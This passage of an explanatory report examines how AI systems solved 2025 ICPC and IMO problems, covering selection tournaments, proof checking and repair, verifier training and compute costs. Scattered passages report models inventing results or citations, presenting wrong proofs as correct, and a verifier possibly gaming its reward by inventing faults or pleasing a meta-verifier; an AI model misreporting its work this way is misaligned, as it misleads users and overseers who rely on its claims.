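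The 11 correct first submissions are more informative than the nine attempts at the last problem, because they show that the selection step was good at picking correct programs. If it had picked a correct one only 80% of the time, the chance of doing so 11 times in a row would have been 0.8^11, or about 9%. Crouse reports that both models tried the problems multiple times, so there were candidates to choose from, but OpenAI hasn't said how many.

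Rohaninejad also said that OpenAI had trained no model specifically for the ICPC and had used "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". With the word "bespoke", OpenAI is claiming only that it didn't build a harness specially for this contest. The system still needed a scaffold in the ordinary sense, a program to organise the work, because two models generated many candidates and one of them chose among the results.

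GPT-5 solving 11 problems doesn't show that anyone with a subscription could have done the same, even though the model was already on sale. A subscriber who asks GPT-5 once doesn't get the extra attempts, or a stronger unreleased model to pick the best answer. Some Codeforces commenters doubted that the public version could solve Problem C.

### Problem C, which no team solved

Problem C, "Bride of Pipe Stream", is about storing a chemical called Flubber, which flows from a factory into a network of stations. You decide how each station splits its incoming flow among its outgoing ducts. Each duct then divides its flow among lower stations and reservoirs in fixed percentages, and some may leak away. The goal is to fill all the reservoirs as quickly as possible, which means maximizing the flow to the reservoir that receives the least.

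A test can have up to 10,000 stations and 20,000 ducts, but at most three reservoirs. The program has 12 seconds per test and must give the answer, a percentage, to within one millionth. *ICPC 2025*, an online archive of worked solutions, reproduces the problem and gives a solution that uses essentially the method Lin and Cheng describe for Gemini.

One of the sample inputs is small enough to do by hand. It has one station, two reservoirs (call them A and B) and three ducts:

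| Duct | Share of its flow reaching A | Share of its flow reaching B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% |

Sending everything down duct 3 leaves A with only 40%. The best split sends 5/7 of the flow down duct 3 and 2/7 down duct 1, which gives each reservoir 3/7, or 42.86%. Finding such a split is hard in a network with thousands of stations, because there are infinitely many ways to divide the flow and the right choice at one station depends on the choices at all the others.

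Gemini's solution starts by giving each reservoir a priority, with the priorities adding up to 1. It then maximises the sum of each reservoir's inflow multiplied by its priority. This is much easier than maximising the smallest inflow, because a litre of Flubber reaching a reservoir is now worth the same however much that reservoir already has. Each station can therefore send its whole flow down whichever duct is worth most, instead of choosing among infinitely many ways to split it.

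A duct's value depends on the values of the stations it feeds, which the program can calculate by dynamic programming. Flubber only flows downhill, so the program can start with the lowest station and work up, calculating each station's value once and storing it for the stations above. The number of routes can double at each level, so no computer could get through a network of 10,000 stations by following every route separately.

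**The minimax theorem.** So far the program has solved a different problem, because a weighted total can be high even when one reservoir gets nothing. But a weighted average can't be smaller than the smallest number in it, so the best weighted total for any choice of priorities is an upper limit on the true answer.

In the example, equal priorities make duct 3 worth 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 50% and the other two ducts 25% each, so the true answer can't be more than 50%. With priorities of 6/7 for A and 1/7 for B, ducts 1 and 3 are each worth 42.86% and duct 2 only 7.14%, so the limit falls to 42.86%, which is the true answer.

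The minimax theorem guarantees that the lowest upper limit equals the best achievable result. It requires that any two ways of running the network can be mixed in any proportion, which the adjustable stations allow. Without the theorem, there would be no guarantee that any upper limit the program calculated was attainable.

**Nested ternary search.** The program still has to find the priorities that give the lowest limit. The limit is a bowl-shaped function of the priorities, with no separate dips where a search could get stuck, so the program can use a ternary search. This tests two points inside a range, discards the end third next to the worse one and repeats.

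With three reservoirs, there are two priorities to choose, since the third is whatever remains. For each value of the first priority that an outer search tries, an inner search therefore has to find the best value of the second.

The archive's program uses a closely related method called golden-section search, with 80 rounds at each level. It passes through the network about 6,700 times, whereas checking a grid of priorities in steps of one millionth would take about 500 billion passes. The limit of three reservoirs is also a clue for contestants, because each extra reservoir would add another layer of search and multiply the work again.

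All four steps are standard techniques. The hard part is recognizing that a question about pipes calls for this combination, and Gemini found it within half an hour. Language models are trained on a lot of text about minimax theorems, so the problem may have suited Gemini better than the students. According to Crouse, El-Kishky said on The Neuron podcast that some contest problems were hard for people and fairly easy for AI, and others were the reverse.

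No team solved C, and only four of the 139 teams submitted anything for it, once each. Teams had to choose how to spend their five hours, and most were still working on problems they could see others solving. C was clearly very hard, but the scoreboard doesn't show how many teams would have solved it if they had spent the whole afternoon on it.

Gemini also did not have to prove that the minimax theorem applied, whereas an IMO marker would have required a proof. It could have guessed that the theorem applied, tested the guess on small networks and submitted the program.

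### Same problems, different conditions

The students and the AI systems had the same problems and the same five-hour limit. Most other conditions were different or remain unknown.

| | Student teams | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the programs | Three students | Several Gemini agents | GPT-5 and an experimental model |
| Where they could run code | One shared computer | Terminals, number not given | A sandbox, capacity not given |
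| Reference material | Team notes and material supplied by the organisers | No statement | No internet access |
| Setting | The contest hall in Baku | Remote, under ICPC rules | A special AI test environment |
| Number of candidate programs | Whatever three people could write | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Sharing a single computer seriously restricts a human team, while agents running in parallel never have to wait for a keyboard. Five hours divided among 12 problems leaves 25 minutes per problem for all typing and debugging. Arizona State University's *ASU’s ICPC team closes World Finals with Highest Honors* describes one student still typing with less than two minutes left while two teammates checked the screen over his shoulder. The team's program for problem B was accepted in minute 298.

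Ticong wrote that OpenAI's models worked with the same hardware as the students, but the machines that wrote the programs must have been different, because models of this size don't run on a contestant's computer. The same machines may have judged both sets of programs, since The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that an official ICPC judge evaluated OpenAI's programs alongside the students' entries. In wording quoted in the Codeforces thread, the ICPC more candidly places OpenAI in an AI test environment attached to the local judge and describes its team as "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment".

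Some commenters took this as a sign that OpenAI had arranged better conditions for itself than Google had. The wording doesn't explain which restrictions were lifted, so it is hard to tell how much they mattered. That uncertainty weakens the comparison between OpenAI's 12 problems and Google's 10, because we can't tell from the scores whether OpenAI's models were better or OpenAI used far more computation.

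Another commenter found it suspicious that OpenAI's system solved C before L, one of the easiest problems. Someone replied with the simple explanation that separate copies of the system worked on all the problems at once. The system would then finish easy and hard problems close together and in a fairly haphazard order.

The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were "complete and accepted", but its review did not cover Google's system, processes or model. OpenAI's models were said to have solved all 12 problems "under ICPC oversight", and one commenter reasonably asked what the oversight had involved. As with the IMO, the organisers could vouch for the answers, but there is only the companies' word for the number of machines, the number of discarded attempts and the absence of human help.

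The announcements caused less trouble than those in July. Both companies waited until 17 September, almost two weeks after the contest, and posted within five minutes of each other.

### Google's claim about earlier finals

Lin and Cheng add that, in Google's internal studies, a similar version of Deep Think reached gold-medal level on the 2023 and 2024 World Finals, performing as well as the world's top 20 competitive programmers. If so, the 2025 result was not luck, but these studies are much weaker evidence than that result because the older problems were already public.

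The ICPC (2024) problem set went online in September 2024, months before Google released Gemini 2.5. People discuss problems like these at length and publish their solutions, so a model trained on large amounts of web text could easily have seen both the problems and working programs for them. This exposure, called contamination, can make recall look like reasoning.

*MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new mathematics contests as soon as the problems come out, found strong signs of contamination in results on AIME 2024, an American school contest. Models still achieved impressive scores on harder contests from 2025, which were too recent for them to have memorised. Contamination can therefore inflate a score without accounting for all of it, and this may also be true of Google's results on the older finals.

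Google could have tested for memorization by altering the old problems so that a memorized solution no longer worked, or prevented it by excluding the problems and their solutions from training. Lin and Cheng mention neither precaution, and they don't give the number of problems solved or the total time for either year. Without this information, the claim about 2023 and 2024 adds little to what the 2025 contest had already shown.

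Even a new problem set may include something a model has seen before. One programmer who worked through most of the set after the contest complained that Problem K had already appeared on AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. But one familiar problem could account for only one of the ten Google solved or the twelve OpenAI solved, and there was no published solution to "Bride of Pipe Stream" that a model could have memorized.

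### OpenAI at the informatics olympiad

OpenAI had already done well that summer at the 2025 IOI, the informatics olympiad for school students. Its system placed first among the AI entrants and sixth overall, behind five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. It had the same five-hour time limit and 50-submission limit as the students. Several general-purpose models generated programs, and another model and a simple heuristic chose which to submit. OpenAI took part in the online track, so IOI staff did not supervise its system on site.

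Noam Brown said that the best model in the group was the one that reached gold-medal level at the IMO, and that OpenAI had used it unmodified. This is stronger evidence for OpenAI's claim that its method is general than anything the company published in July, because the same model apparently did well at both proofs and programming.

OpenAI's attempt at the 2024 IOI shows how much an automatic judge can do. OpenAI used a model specially trained for programming and an elaborate hand-built selection procedure, but reached only the 49th percentile. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in a Codeforces post by sberens, the system generated many programs for each problem and chose 50 to submit. It ranked them using the public tests, model-written tests, and a learned scoring function. Choosing at random would have earned 156 points on average, and the procedure added nearly 60.

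OpenAI then let the same model make 10,000 submissions per problem. Its score rose to 362, above the gold threshold, without any selection procedure. The model could already write gold-medal programs but couldn't reliably identify them, and with enough submissions it didn't need to, because the judge checked each one. In 2025 the system passed the gold threshold within the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem, so the models had become better at writing correct programs, at identifying them, or both.

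Public models did less well without this kind of support. *LiveOIBench* (2025) tested 34 models on 403 problems from 72 informatics contests. GPT-5, which wrote 11 of OpenAI's 12 ICPC solutions, outperformed about 82% of human contestants on average, while OpenAI's system at the IOI outperformed 98%. The contests were different, so the gap only roughly indicates how much extra attempts, good selection and a stronger unreleased model helped.

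## What public models did on the same IMO problems

Neither OpenAI nor Google has disclosed how many attempts its system made at each IMO problem, or exactly how it chose among them. Outside researchers gave the same six problems to models that anyone could pay to use, and published their prompts and the resulting proofs. These tests show how well a known model could do with a known method, but not what the two companies did. The scores date from July to autumn 2025. Models have since improved so much that the testing project MathArena has retired its competition benchmarks (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks*).

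### MathArena's knockout tournament

In July, MathArena, run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tested public models on the IMO problems. The best was Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's ordinary reasoning model, which averaged 13.3 points out of 42, or just under 32%. GPT-5, released in August, scored 16 points, or 38%. Both scores were below the 19 points needed for a bronze medal.

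Each model submitted four answers to each problem. According to *MathArena*, each was the winner of a knockout tournament among 32 candidate answers.

The model first writes 32 separate proofs. Its instructions require every step of the argument and forbid obscure theorems, but allow results famous enough to have a Wikipedia page. A program then pairs up the proofs and gives each pair back to the same model, which picks the better one. The winners are paired again in each round until one proof is left for the human markers. Each comparison eliminates one proof, so the tournament needs 31 comparisons, and a single answer takes 63 calls to the model instead of one. GPT-5's 24 answers cost about $200.

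A tournament is useful because the model only has to choose the better of two proofs, not decide whether either is correct. Suppose just one of the 32 proofs is correct. A random choice would find it 3% of the time. If the model prefers a correct proof to a wrong one 90% of the time, the correct proof wins all five rounds with probability 0.9^5, or 0.59. At 70%, the probability is 0.17, still about five times that of a random choice. But a tournament always produces a winner, so if all 32 proofs are wrong, the markers receive a wrong proof, whereas OpenAI's system could return no answer to Problem 6.

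*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing one proof from several attempts. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of 60 hard competition problems, and human judges marked them all. A proof picked at random was correct 26% of the time. When o4-mini marked the proofs one by one and submitted the best, the figure rose to about 36%. A simple knockout tournament, in which proofs were compared in pairs, reached about 44%. The best method, a tournament with many more comparisons and chess-style ratings, reached 47%. Every method chose from the same eight proofs, so the whole gain came from better selection.

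Models are less accurate when they judge their own proofs, though. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict on 79% of its own proofs, but on 81% to 92% of the proofs by three other models. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were also least accurate when judging their own proofs.

The scores below are averages over each model's four answers, out of 7 points per problem.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
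|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Problem 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Problem 3 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Problem 4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Problem 5 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Problem 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 16.0 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Cost of six answers | $54 | $108 | $56 | $26 | $132 | $15 |

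Expert graders wrote a marking scheme meant to resemble the IMO's, and two of them independently marked each proof without knowing which model had written it. They had no access to the official scheme, so an IMO coordinator might have given a point more or less on some proofs, but such differences would hardly raise a score from 13 points to 35.

One of the graders also looked through a sample of the proofs that lost in the tournaments. Many were very weak, and the grader's impression was that scores would have been below 10% without any selection. If that estimate is roughly right, the tournament at least tripled Gemini's score. The grader also found some losing proofs more coherent than the winners but with more factual errors, which suggests that the models were not simply rewarding good prose.

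Gemini's remaining failures may have occurred because none of the 32 proofs was correct, or because the model discarded a correct one. Nobody marked all the candidates, so the scores don't distinguish between these possibilities. On Problem 2, where Gemini scored zero in four tournaments, the pool probably contained no correct proof.

### Checking and repairing a proof

Later in July, Huang and Yang (2025) reported in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* that the same model could solve five of the six problems when a program they had written made it check and rewrite its own proofs. They hadn't trained the model further.

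They started from a limit on the length of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. The model could write at most 32,768 tokens (small pieces of text) before giving an answer, and proving even a trivial fact could take a few thousand. On IMO problems it almost always used the whole allowance, so many first drafts were bad because the model had run out of room. A tournament doesn't help with this because each attempt still stops at 32,768 tokens, even though thirty-two attempts may use a million between them.

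Huang and Yang let the reasoning continue past the limit by splitting the work into six steps.

1. *Solution.* The model writes a first proof. The prompt warns that a correct answer with flawed reasoning counts as a failure, and tells the model to present only partial results if it can't finish.

2. *Self-improvement.* The model gets its draft back with a fresh allowance of 32,768 tokens, and reviews and continues it. Huang and Yang saw a noticeable improvement at this point.

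3. *Verification.* A different prompt casts the model as an IMO grader who must find faults without fixing them. The model goes through the proof line by line and writes a bug report. A critical error, such as a miscalculation, breaks the argument, so the grader skips everything that depends on it. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a full argument, so the grader assumes it and reads on.

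4. *Review of the bug report.* The model checks the complaints themselves, since some are mistaken or pedantic.

5. *Correction.* The model revises the proof. If it disagrees with a complaint, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding, much as a researcher might after an unfair referee report. The proof then goes back to step 3.

6. *Acceptance or rejection.* The program accepts a proof only if it passes verification five times. It gives up on a proof if critical errors or major gaps keep turning up.

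The five-pass rule can make a mediocre verifier quite reliable. The earlier example had one correct proof in five and a verifier that accepts 90% of correct proofs and 30% of wrong ones, so a proof that passed one check was correct with probability 0.43. A wrong proof passes all five checks with probability 0.3^5, or 0.002, and a correct one with probability 0.9^5, or 0.59. A proof that passes all five is therefore correct with probability 0.98. The rule also rejects about four correct proofs in ten, but the model can reword those and try again.

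This assumes the five checks are independent, but they aren't, because a model that overlooks a subtle error once may well overlook it every time. Huang and Yang say their verifier seldom missed a critical error and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed, but they didn't measure this.

They later ran the same program with Grok 4 and GPT-5, and report that all three models solved Problems 1 to 5. For comparison, they quote best-of-32 scores from MathArena of 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok 4 and 38.1% for GPT-5. *MathArena* gives a lower score for Grok 4, 5 points or 12%. They put their own accuracy at about 85.7%, although five problems out of six is 83.3%.

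All three models failed on Problem 6. Gemini found the obvious tiling with 4048 tiles and tried to prove that no tiling could use fewer. Its proof relies on the claim that every tile lies either entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the holes. The central tile of the 4 by 4 windmill is a counterexample, because it is left of the hole in the second row and right of the hole in the third.

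### The hints, and who marked the proofs

In the first version of their experiment, Huang and Yang added a sentence to two of the problems. The sentence for Problem 1 was "Let us try to solve the problem by induction," and the one for Problem 2 suggested using analytic geometry, which works with coordinates.

Huang and Yang argued that these hints only saved computation. Induction is a standard way to prove statements about all whole numbers, so a system with many agents would surely tell one of them to try it. This is reasonable, since trying ten standard methods in parallel takes ten times the computation but no new idea. Still, the hints addressed problems that Gemini had found hard. Apart from Problem 6, Problems 1 and 2 were its lowest-scoring problems in MathArena's test. Induction is central to Chen's solution to Problem 1, and with the hint about coordinates, Gemini's first attempt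 at Problem 2 had only small calculation errors. Huang and Yang called Problem 2 the easiest of the six for AI, although the public models in MathArena's test scored almost nothing on it.

Huang and Yang then removed both sentences, changed nothing else and still got solutions, "albeit at a higher computational cost". This answers the objection that the model needed a person to pick the method. They don't report how much more computation it took, so we can't tell how much the hints saved.

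The marking is a weaker point because the program itself accepted or rejected the proofs. Huang and Yang offer the proofs, printed word for word, as their main evidence, so anyone can check whether they are correct. But in August, Epoch AI pointed out that nobody had independently verified the result and that the researchers hadn't registered their plan in advance. The proofs also don't show how many runs failed before the program produced them.

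A later contest removed most of these doubts about the method, but not about the IMO result itself. MathArena ran the published program with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students and marked the proofs. The program scored 94.5%, which Huang and Yang say would have placed it third among the 434 human participants. Gemini alone scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd. The program was published before the contest, so nobody could have tailored it to the problems, and the graders had not designed it.

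### Choosing a proof or repairing one

The same model earned 13.3 points on the IMO with a tournament and produced five apparently complete proofs with repeated repair. There is good reason to expect repair to do better, because a tournament can only choose among finished proofs. If all 32 are flawed, the best it can do is submit the least flawed one. Gemini's scores of 3.3 and 4.0 on Problems 4 and 5 seem to fit this pattern, and according to Epoch AI, MathArena thought at the time that the gap to full marks on them was fairly small. Repair can start from a flawed draft, as long as the draft has enough of the right approach for the model to fix the rest. For example, the verifier caught slips in the coordinate calculation for Problem 2 that would have stayed in the proof in a tournament.

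The comparison is suggestive but far from a controlled experiment, mainly because Huang and Yang don't report how much computation they used. For Problem 3, they started from 20 drafts. If each draft went through one round of self-improvement and one check, that would be 60 calls to the model before any corrections, about as many as a whole tournament. The total may have been several times larger.

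The prompts also differed. Huang and Yang had been using their verifier for some time before the IMO, while MathArena gives every model the same instructions and avoids tuning them. MathArena's graders marked proofs without knowing their source, which Huang and Yang could not do.

The scores also measure different things. MathArena averages four answers, while Huang and Yang count a problem as solved once their program has found a proof. By their account of MathArena's results, Gemini solved Problem 3 about half the time with 32 samples, which MathArena scored as 5.0 out of 7 but they would count as solved. This difference could explain one of the five problems, but not Problem 2, where four tournaments yielded no points.

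Repair probably works better than selection alone for a model that runs out of tokens while reasoning, and the large gain in the university contest supports this. The size of the advantage is unknown, and measuring it would require testing both methods with the same model, number of tokens and graders.

### Epoch AI's test of the public Deep Think

Google released a public version of Deep Think on 1 August 2025, for subscribers paying $250 a month. *Deep Think in the Gemini app* (Willison, 2025) quotes the announcement, in which Google called it a "variation" of the contest model. The contest model took hours over a hard problem. The public version was faster but reached only bronze level on the 2025 IMO by Google's own assessment, with a score of 61%, or about 26 points.

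Google then paid Epoch AI to evaluate the public version of Deep Think, and Epoch AI kept control over what it published. The main test was FrontierMath, a set of 350 mostly unpublished problems that range from advanced undergraduate mathematics to research. The problems have short answers, so Deep Think did not have to write proofs. Google offered no API for the model, so four people typed the problems into the app over several days and took screenshots to show that Deep Think was switched on. If the app returned nothing, they tried again up to ten times, but nine problems never got a response.

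Deep Think answered 29% of the problems in the three easier tiers and 10% of those in the hardest tier, both records at the time. It was good at recalling relevant mathematics and doing long calculations accurately. In the app it could also run code and search the web, which Google's contest system did not do.

Two mathematicians who tried it on their own work found it a useful research assistant. Dan Romik gave it a graduate textbook he had written, and it found a logical error in the commentary on a proof but also reported many errors that weren't there. Paata Ivanisvili gave it eight problems from his research, and for six of them it cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the result it claimed. It could also fail on much easier questions. When asked how many trucks are needed to carry 80 flagstones of 75 pounds each, with a limit of 2,000 pounds per truck, it divided the total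 weight by the limit and answered three. Each truck can hold only 26 whole stones, so three trucks carry 78 and a fourth is needed.

The most relevant part of the evaluation used two problems from the 2024 IMO. Chen had rated their difficulty at 35 and 40, in the wide gap between the five problems that the systems solved in 2025 and Problem 6. Deep Think failed to solve either problem in ten attempts at each. Both problems were public before its training ended, so it might have produced a correct proof from memory, which makes its failures stronger evidence of its limits.

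In one of them, a snail has to cross a large board with hidden monsters, and the question is how many attempts it needs to be sure of getting across. The surprising answer is three. Deep Think gave that answer four times out of ten, always with an invalid argument, and gave 2022 another four times. The other problem was the hardest that AlphaProof had solved. Deep Think got the wrong answer nine times. The tenth time, it found the right example but made up a result to finish the proof.

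The contest system may have done better on problems like these. On one benchmark, it scored the equivalent of 32 out of 42 on altered versions of the 2024 problems. The other four problems were worth at most 28 points, so it must have earned at least four on the altered versions of the snail problem and the AlphaProof problem combined. Google designed the benchmark, and the alterations may have made some problems easier, but the score is a reason not to assume that the contest system would fail on the same problems as the public version.

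### More computation or new training?

Taken together, the tests give five scores on the same exam for Google's models.

| System | Use of computation | Points out of 42 | Who marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no selection | One attempt | Below about 4, a rough estimate | One MathArena grader, from a sample |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, tournament | 32 attempts and 31 comparisons | 13.3 | MathArena's graders |
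| Public Deep Think | Parallel thinking, amount undisclosed | About 26 | Google |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, checking and repair | Amount undisclosed | 35, if all five proofs are complete | Huang and Yang |
| Contest version of Deep Think | Hours of parallel thinking, amount undisclosed | 35 | IMO coordinators |

Epoch AI concluded in August that extra test-time compute "gets much of the way to gold". A best-of-32 tournament, which uses 10 to 100 times as much computation as a single attempt, had already improved public models' results considerably. Huang and Yang's result also supported this conclusion. If their proofs are correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro already had the mathematical ability to solve all five problems, and Google could have reached 35 points without training it further.

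Training still matters. *MathArena* ran all six models through the same tournament with the same number of candidates, and their scores ranged from 2.9 to 16. Grok 4 cost the most and scored 5, partly because many of its proofs were little more than a final answer. Extra attempts are worth paying for only when the model sometimes writes a good proof and can recognise one, and both abilities come from training.

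Google's training also seems to have changed how Deep Think does mathematics. Epoch AI found that Deep Think relied much less on coordinates in geometry than other models did. Running a model for longer wouldn't obviously cause this difference. Epoch AI suggested that Google might have trained Deep Think on data from AlphaGeometry, and a Google representative had already said that AlphaProof generated training data for it. This is compatible with Tay's account that the team dropped AlphaProof, since a system can supply training data without being used in the exam.

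New training was probably not necessary to solve these five problems, but it may still have contributed much to the success of the systems that Google and OpenAI used. Training and computation can substitute for each other. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts needs about a tenth as many attempts as one that succeeds once in a hundred. The companies say that their systems finished within four and a half hours per paper. Huang and Yang don't say how long their runs took or how many failed, so a better-trained model might have reached the same score much faster or more dependably. The five problems were also fairly accessible, so a public model that matched the score on them might not have kept up on harder ones.

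The tests reveal even less about OpenAI's contest model, which was never public, but they provide weak evidence about its "No answer" on Problem 6. Dekoninck and colleagues examined more than 1,700 wrong proofs by public models and found only 114 in which the model reported that it couldn't solve the problem. All but five of those came from o3, an earlier OpenAI model working without an elaborate scaffold. Even o3 more often presented a wrong proof as correct, and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, almost never reported failure. The evidence is weak because the pattern held for one earlier model and not for OpenAI's models in general.

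## Later systems with published methods, and what extra compute bought them

The tests of public models could not separate the effects of training and computation, because the models, prompts and budgets all differed. From November 2025, other developers trained models to write proofs, reached 35 points on the 2025 IMO and published their methods. Some also ran the same model with and without a large search, or changed one part of the system to measure its effect.

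### Rewarding a proof that has no answer key

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its proof-writing model in November 2025. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail how the company scored proofs during training, whereas OpenAI's team had only hinted at its own method. DeepSeek first trained a verifier that reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, and lists any faults. The verifier then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has small errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fatally flawed.

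To train the verifier, the team needed proofs with known scores. They collected 17,503 proof problems from Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics website, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample of the proofs. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and the mathematicians' score. If the mathematicians gave a proof 0.5 and the verifier gave it 1, the reward was 0.5.

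A verifier can still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but inventing the fault. Invented faults do harm later, when a model tries to repair them. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to read the verifier's report and judge whether the faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. Some of the rise may only mean that the verifier learned to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly.

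The generator, which writes the proofs, gets the verifier's score as its reward. When the team asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The team therefore split the reward, giving a weight of 0.76 to the proof and 0.24 to the accuracy of the generator's own assessment. A correct proof that the generator calls correct earns 1. A wrong proof earns 0.24 if the generator calls it wrong for valid reasons, and nothing if it calls it correct.

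A model trained this way earns some reward for admitting failure. OpenAI's "No answer" on Problem 6 could have come from a reward like this, but OpenAI hasn't said how it trained its model to give up.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues automated the scoring by running the verifier many times on each proof and using the meta-verifier to check every reported error. A proof got the lowest score in any report if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports with that score, and it got 1 if the meta-verifier confirmed no errors. This works because checking a reported error is easier than finding one. Automated scoring entirely replaced human scoring in the last two rounds of training.

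### Counting the calls in one search

For hard problems, DeepSeek runs a search in which one model does both the writing and the checking.

1. The model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times.
2. The program picks the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its reports, favouring reports that found a fault.
3. The model writes a revised proof for each pair, and the new proofs join the pool.
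4. The search repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 16 times, but stops as soon as a proof passes all 64 checks.

The first step takes 64 + 64 × 64 = 4,160 calls to the model, and an easy problem can stop there. Each later round produces 64 × 8 = 512 new proofs. If each new proof also gets 64 checks, the round takes 512 + 512 × 64 = 33,280 calls. A problem that goes through all 16 rounds therefore needs 4,160 + 16 × 33,280 = 536,640 calls, more than 98% of them checks. By comparison, a single attempt takes one call and an answer in MathArena's tournament takes 63.

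Requiring a proof to pass 64 checks works only with a very good verifier. If the checks were independent, a verifier that accepts a correct proof 90% of the time would accept it 64 times in a row with probability 0.9^64, or about 0.001. At 99%, the probability would be 0.53. Without special training, a model would probably keep rejecting its own correct proofs until the search ran out of rounds.

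With this search, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved Problems 1 to 5 of the 2025 IMO, according to mathematicians who assessed the proofs for the team. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university contest where the best human score was 90. On the 30 harder problems of IMO-ProofBench, it earned 61.9% of the points, compared with 65.7% for Google's IMO system. On the 30 easier problems, it earned 99.0% and Google's system earned 89.0%.

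Shao and colleagues don't give a score for the 2025 IMO without the search. They show that repeated revision improved proofs for the problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO, and that the model could pick out its better proofs from 32 parallel attempts. Their own verifier scored those proofs, so this is weaker evidence than the human marking.

### The same model with and without a search

SU-01, a small model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several Chinese universities, was tested both with and without a loop like Huang and Yang's, in which it checked and revised its proofs. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* reports that SU-01 reached bronze level (19 to 27 points) on the 2025 IMO when it wrote its proofs directly, and scored 35 with the loop, a gain of 8 to 16 points. Across all 60 problems of IMO-ProofBench, the loop raised its score from 57.6%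 to 70.2%.

Training must account for much of the rest. SU-01 uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at a time, yet without any search it scored higher than the 13.3 points Gemini 2.5 Pro got from a 32-way tournament. It first learned to imitate 338,000 examples written by a larger DeepSeek model, including checks and repairs of proofs. It then went through 200 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct short answers and later whole proofs, with DeepSeekMath-V2 as the judge.

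The chipmaker NVIDIA got a similar gain from a model of the same size. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes a search with 128 proofs per round, 64 checks of each proof and up to eight rounds, or at most 66,560 calls per problem. The model's score on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench rose from 40.7% after the first round to 53.4% after the fifth, as judged by a DeepSeek model. It also scored 35 on the 2025 IMO. A co-author with an IMO gold medal marked four of the five proofs. NVIDIA had a language model mark the fifth, for Problem 2, using a reference solution and a mark scheme, because the proof's coordinate calculation was too long for a person to check easily.

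For each ICPC problem, Nemotron-Cascade 2 used its compute to generate up to 1,000 programs. It solved ten problems, eight of them within 100 submissions each, whereas OpenAI's system made 20 submissions in the whole contest. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a larger general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, solved the same ten with 14 submissions. Both models missed B and G, the two problems that Google's system most likely missed, and both solved C, which no human team solved.

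Google has published a curve of accuracy against computation for Deep Think itself. Feng and colleagues ran it without tools on the 30 harder benchmark problems and had people grade the answers. They ran it only once per problem at each level of computation, so they could not pick the best of several runs. Accuracy rose substantially as they increased computation by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. More computation alone would therefore probably not have improved the July 2025 system much.

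Better training raised the limit, and the January 2026 version of Deep Think peaked at about 90%, according to Luong and Mirrokni (2026) in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*. It also solved Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, given only the problem statement and no internet access, at a setting of 2^12, or 4,096, on Google's relative compute scale. It needed only 2^8 for the snail problem from 2024, which the public Deep Think had failed ten times.

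How a system organises its computation matters too. Aletheia, Google's research agent, sends each proof to a separate verifier. A reviser then makes any small fixes, or the generator starts again if the proof has a critical flaw. Aletheia scored 93% on the same 30 problems, more than Deep Think scored with the same underlying model at any compute level Feng and colleagues tested. It declined to answer one problem and earned 96% of the points on the other 29.

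### NVIDIA's open recipe

NVIDIA's larger system took part officially in the 2026 IMO. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe it in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* and have released its models, training data and code. They made two specialist models from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general model with 550 billion parameters.

They trained the first specialist by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the 414,890 examples. Of these, 14% were first attempts at a proof, 16% were repairs, and 70% were judgements of proofs or judgements of those judgements.

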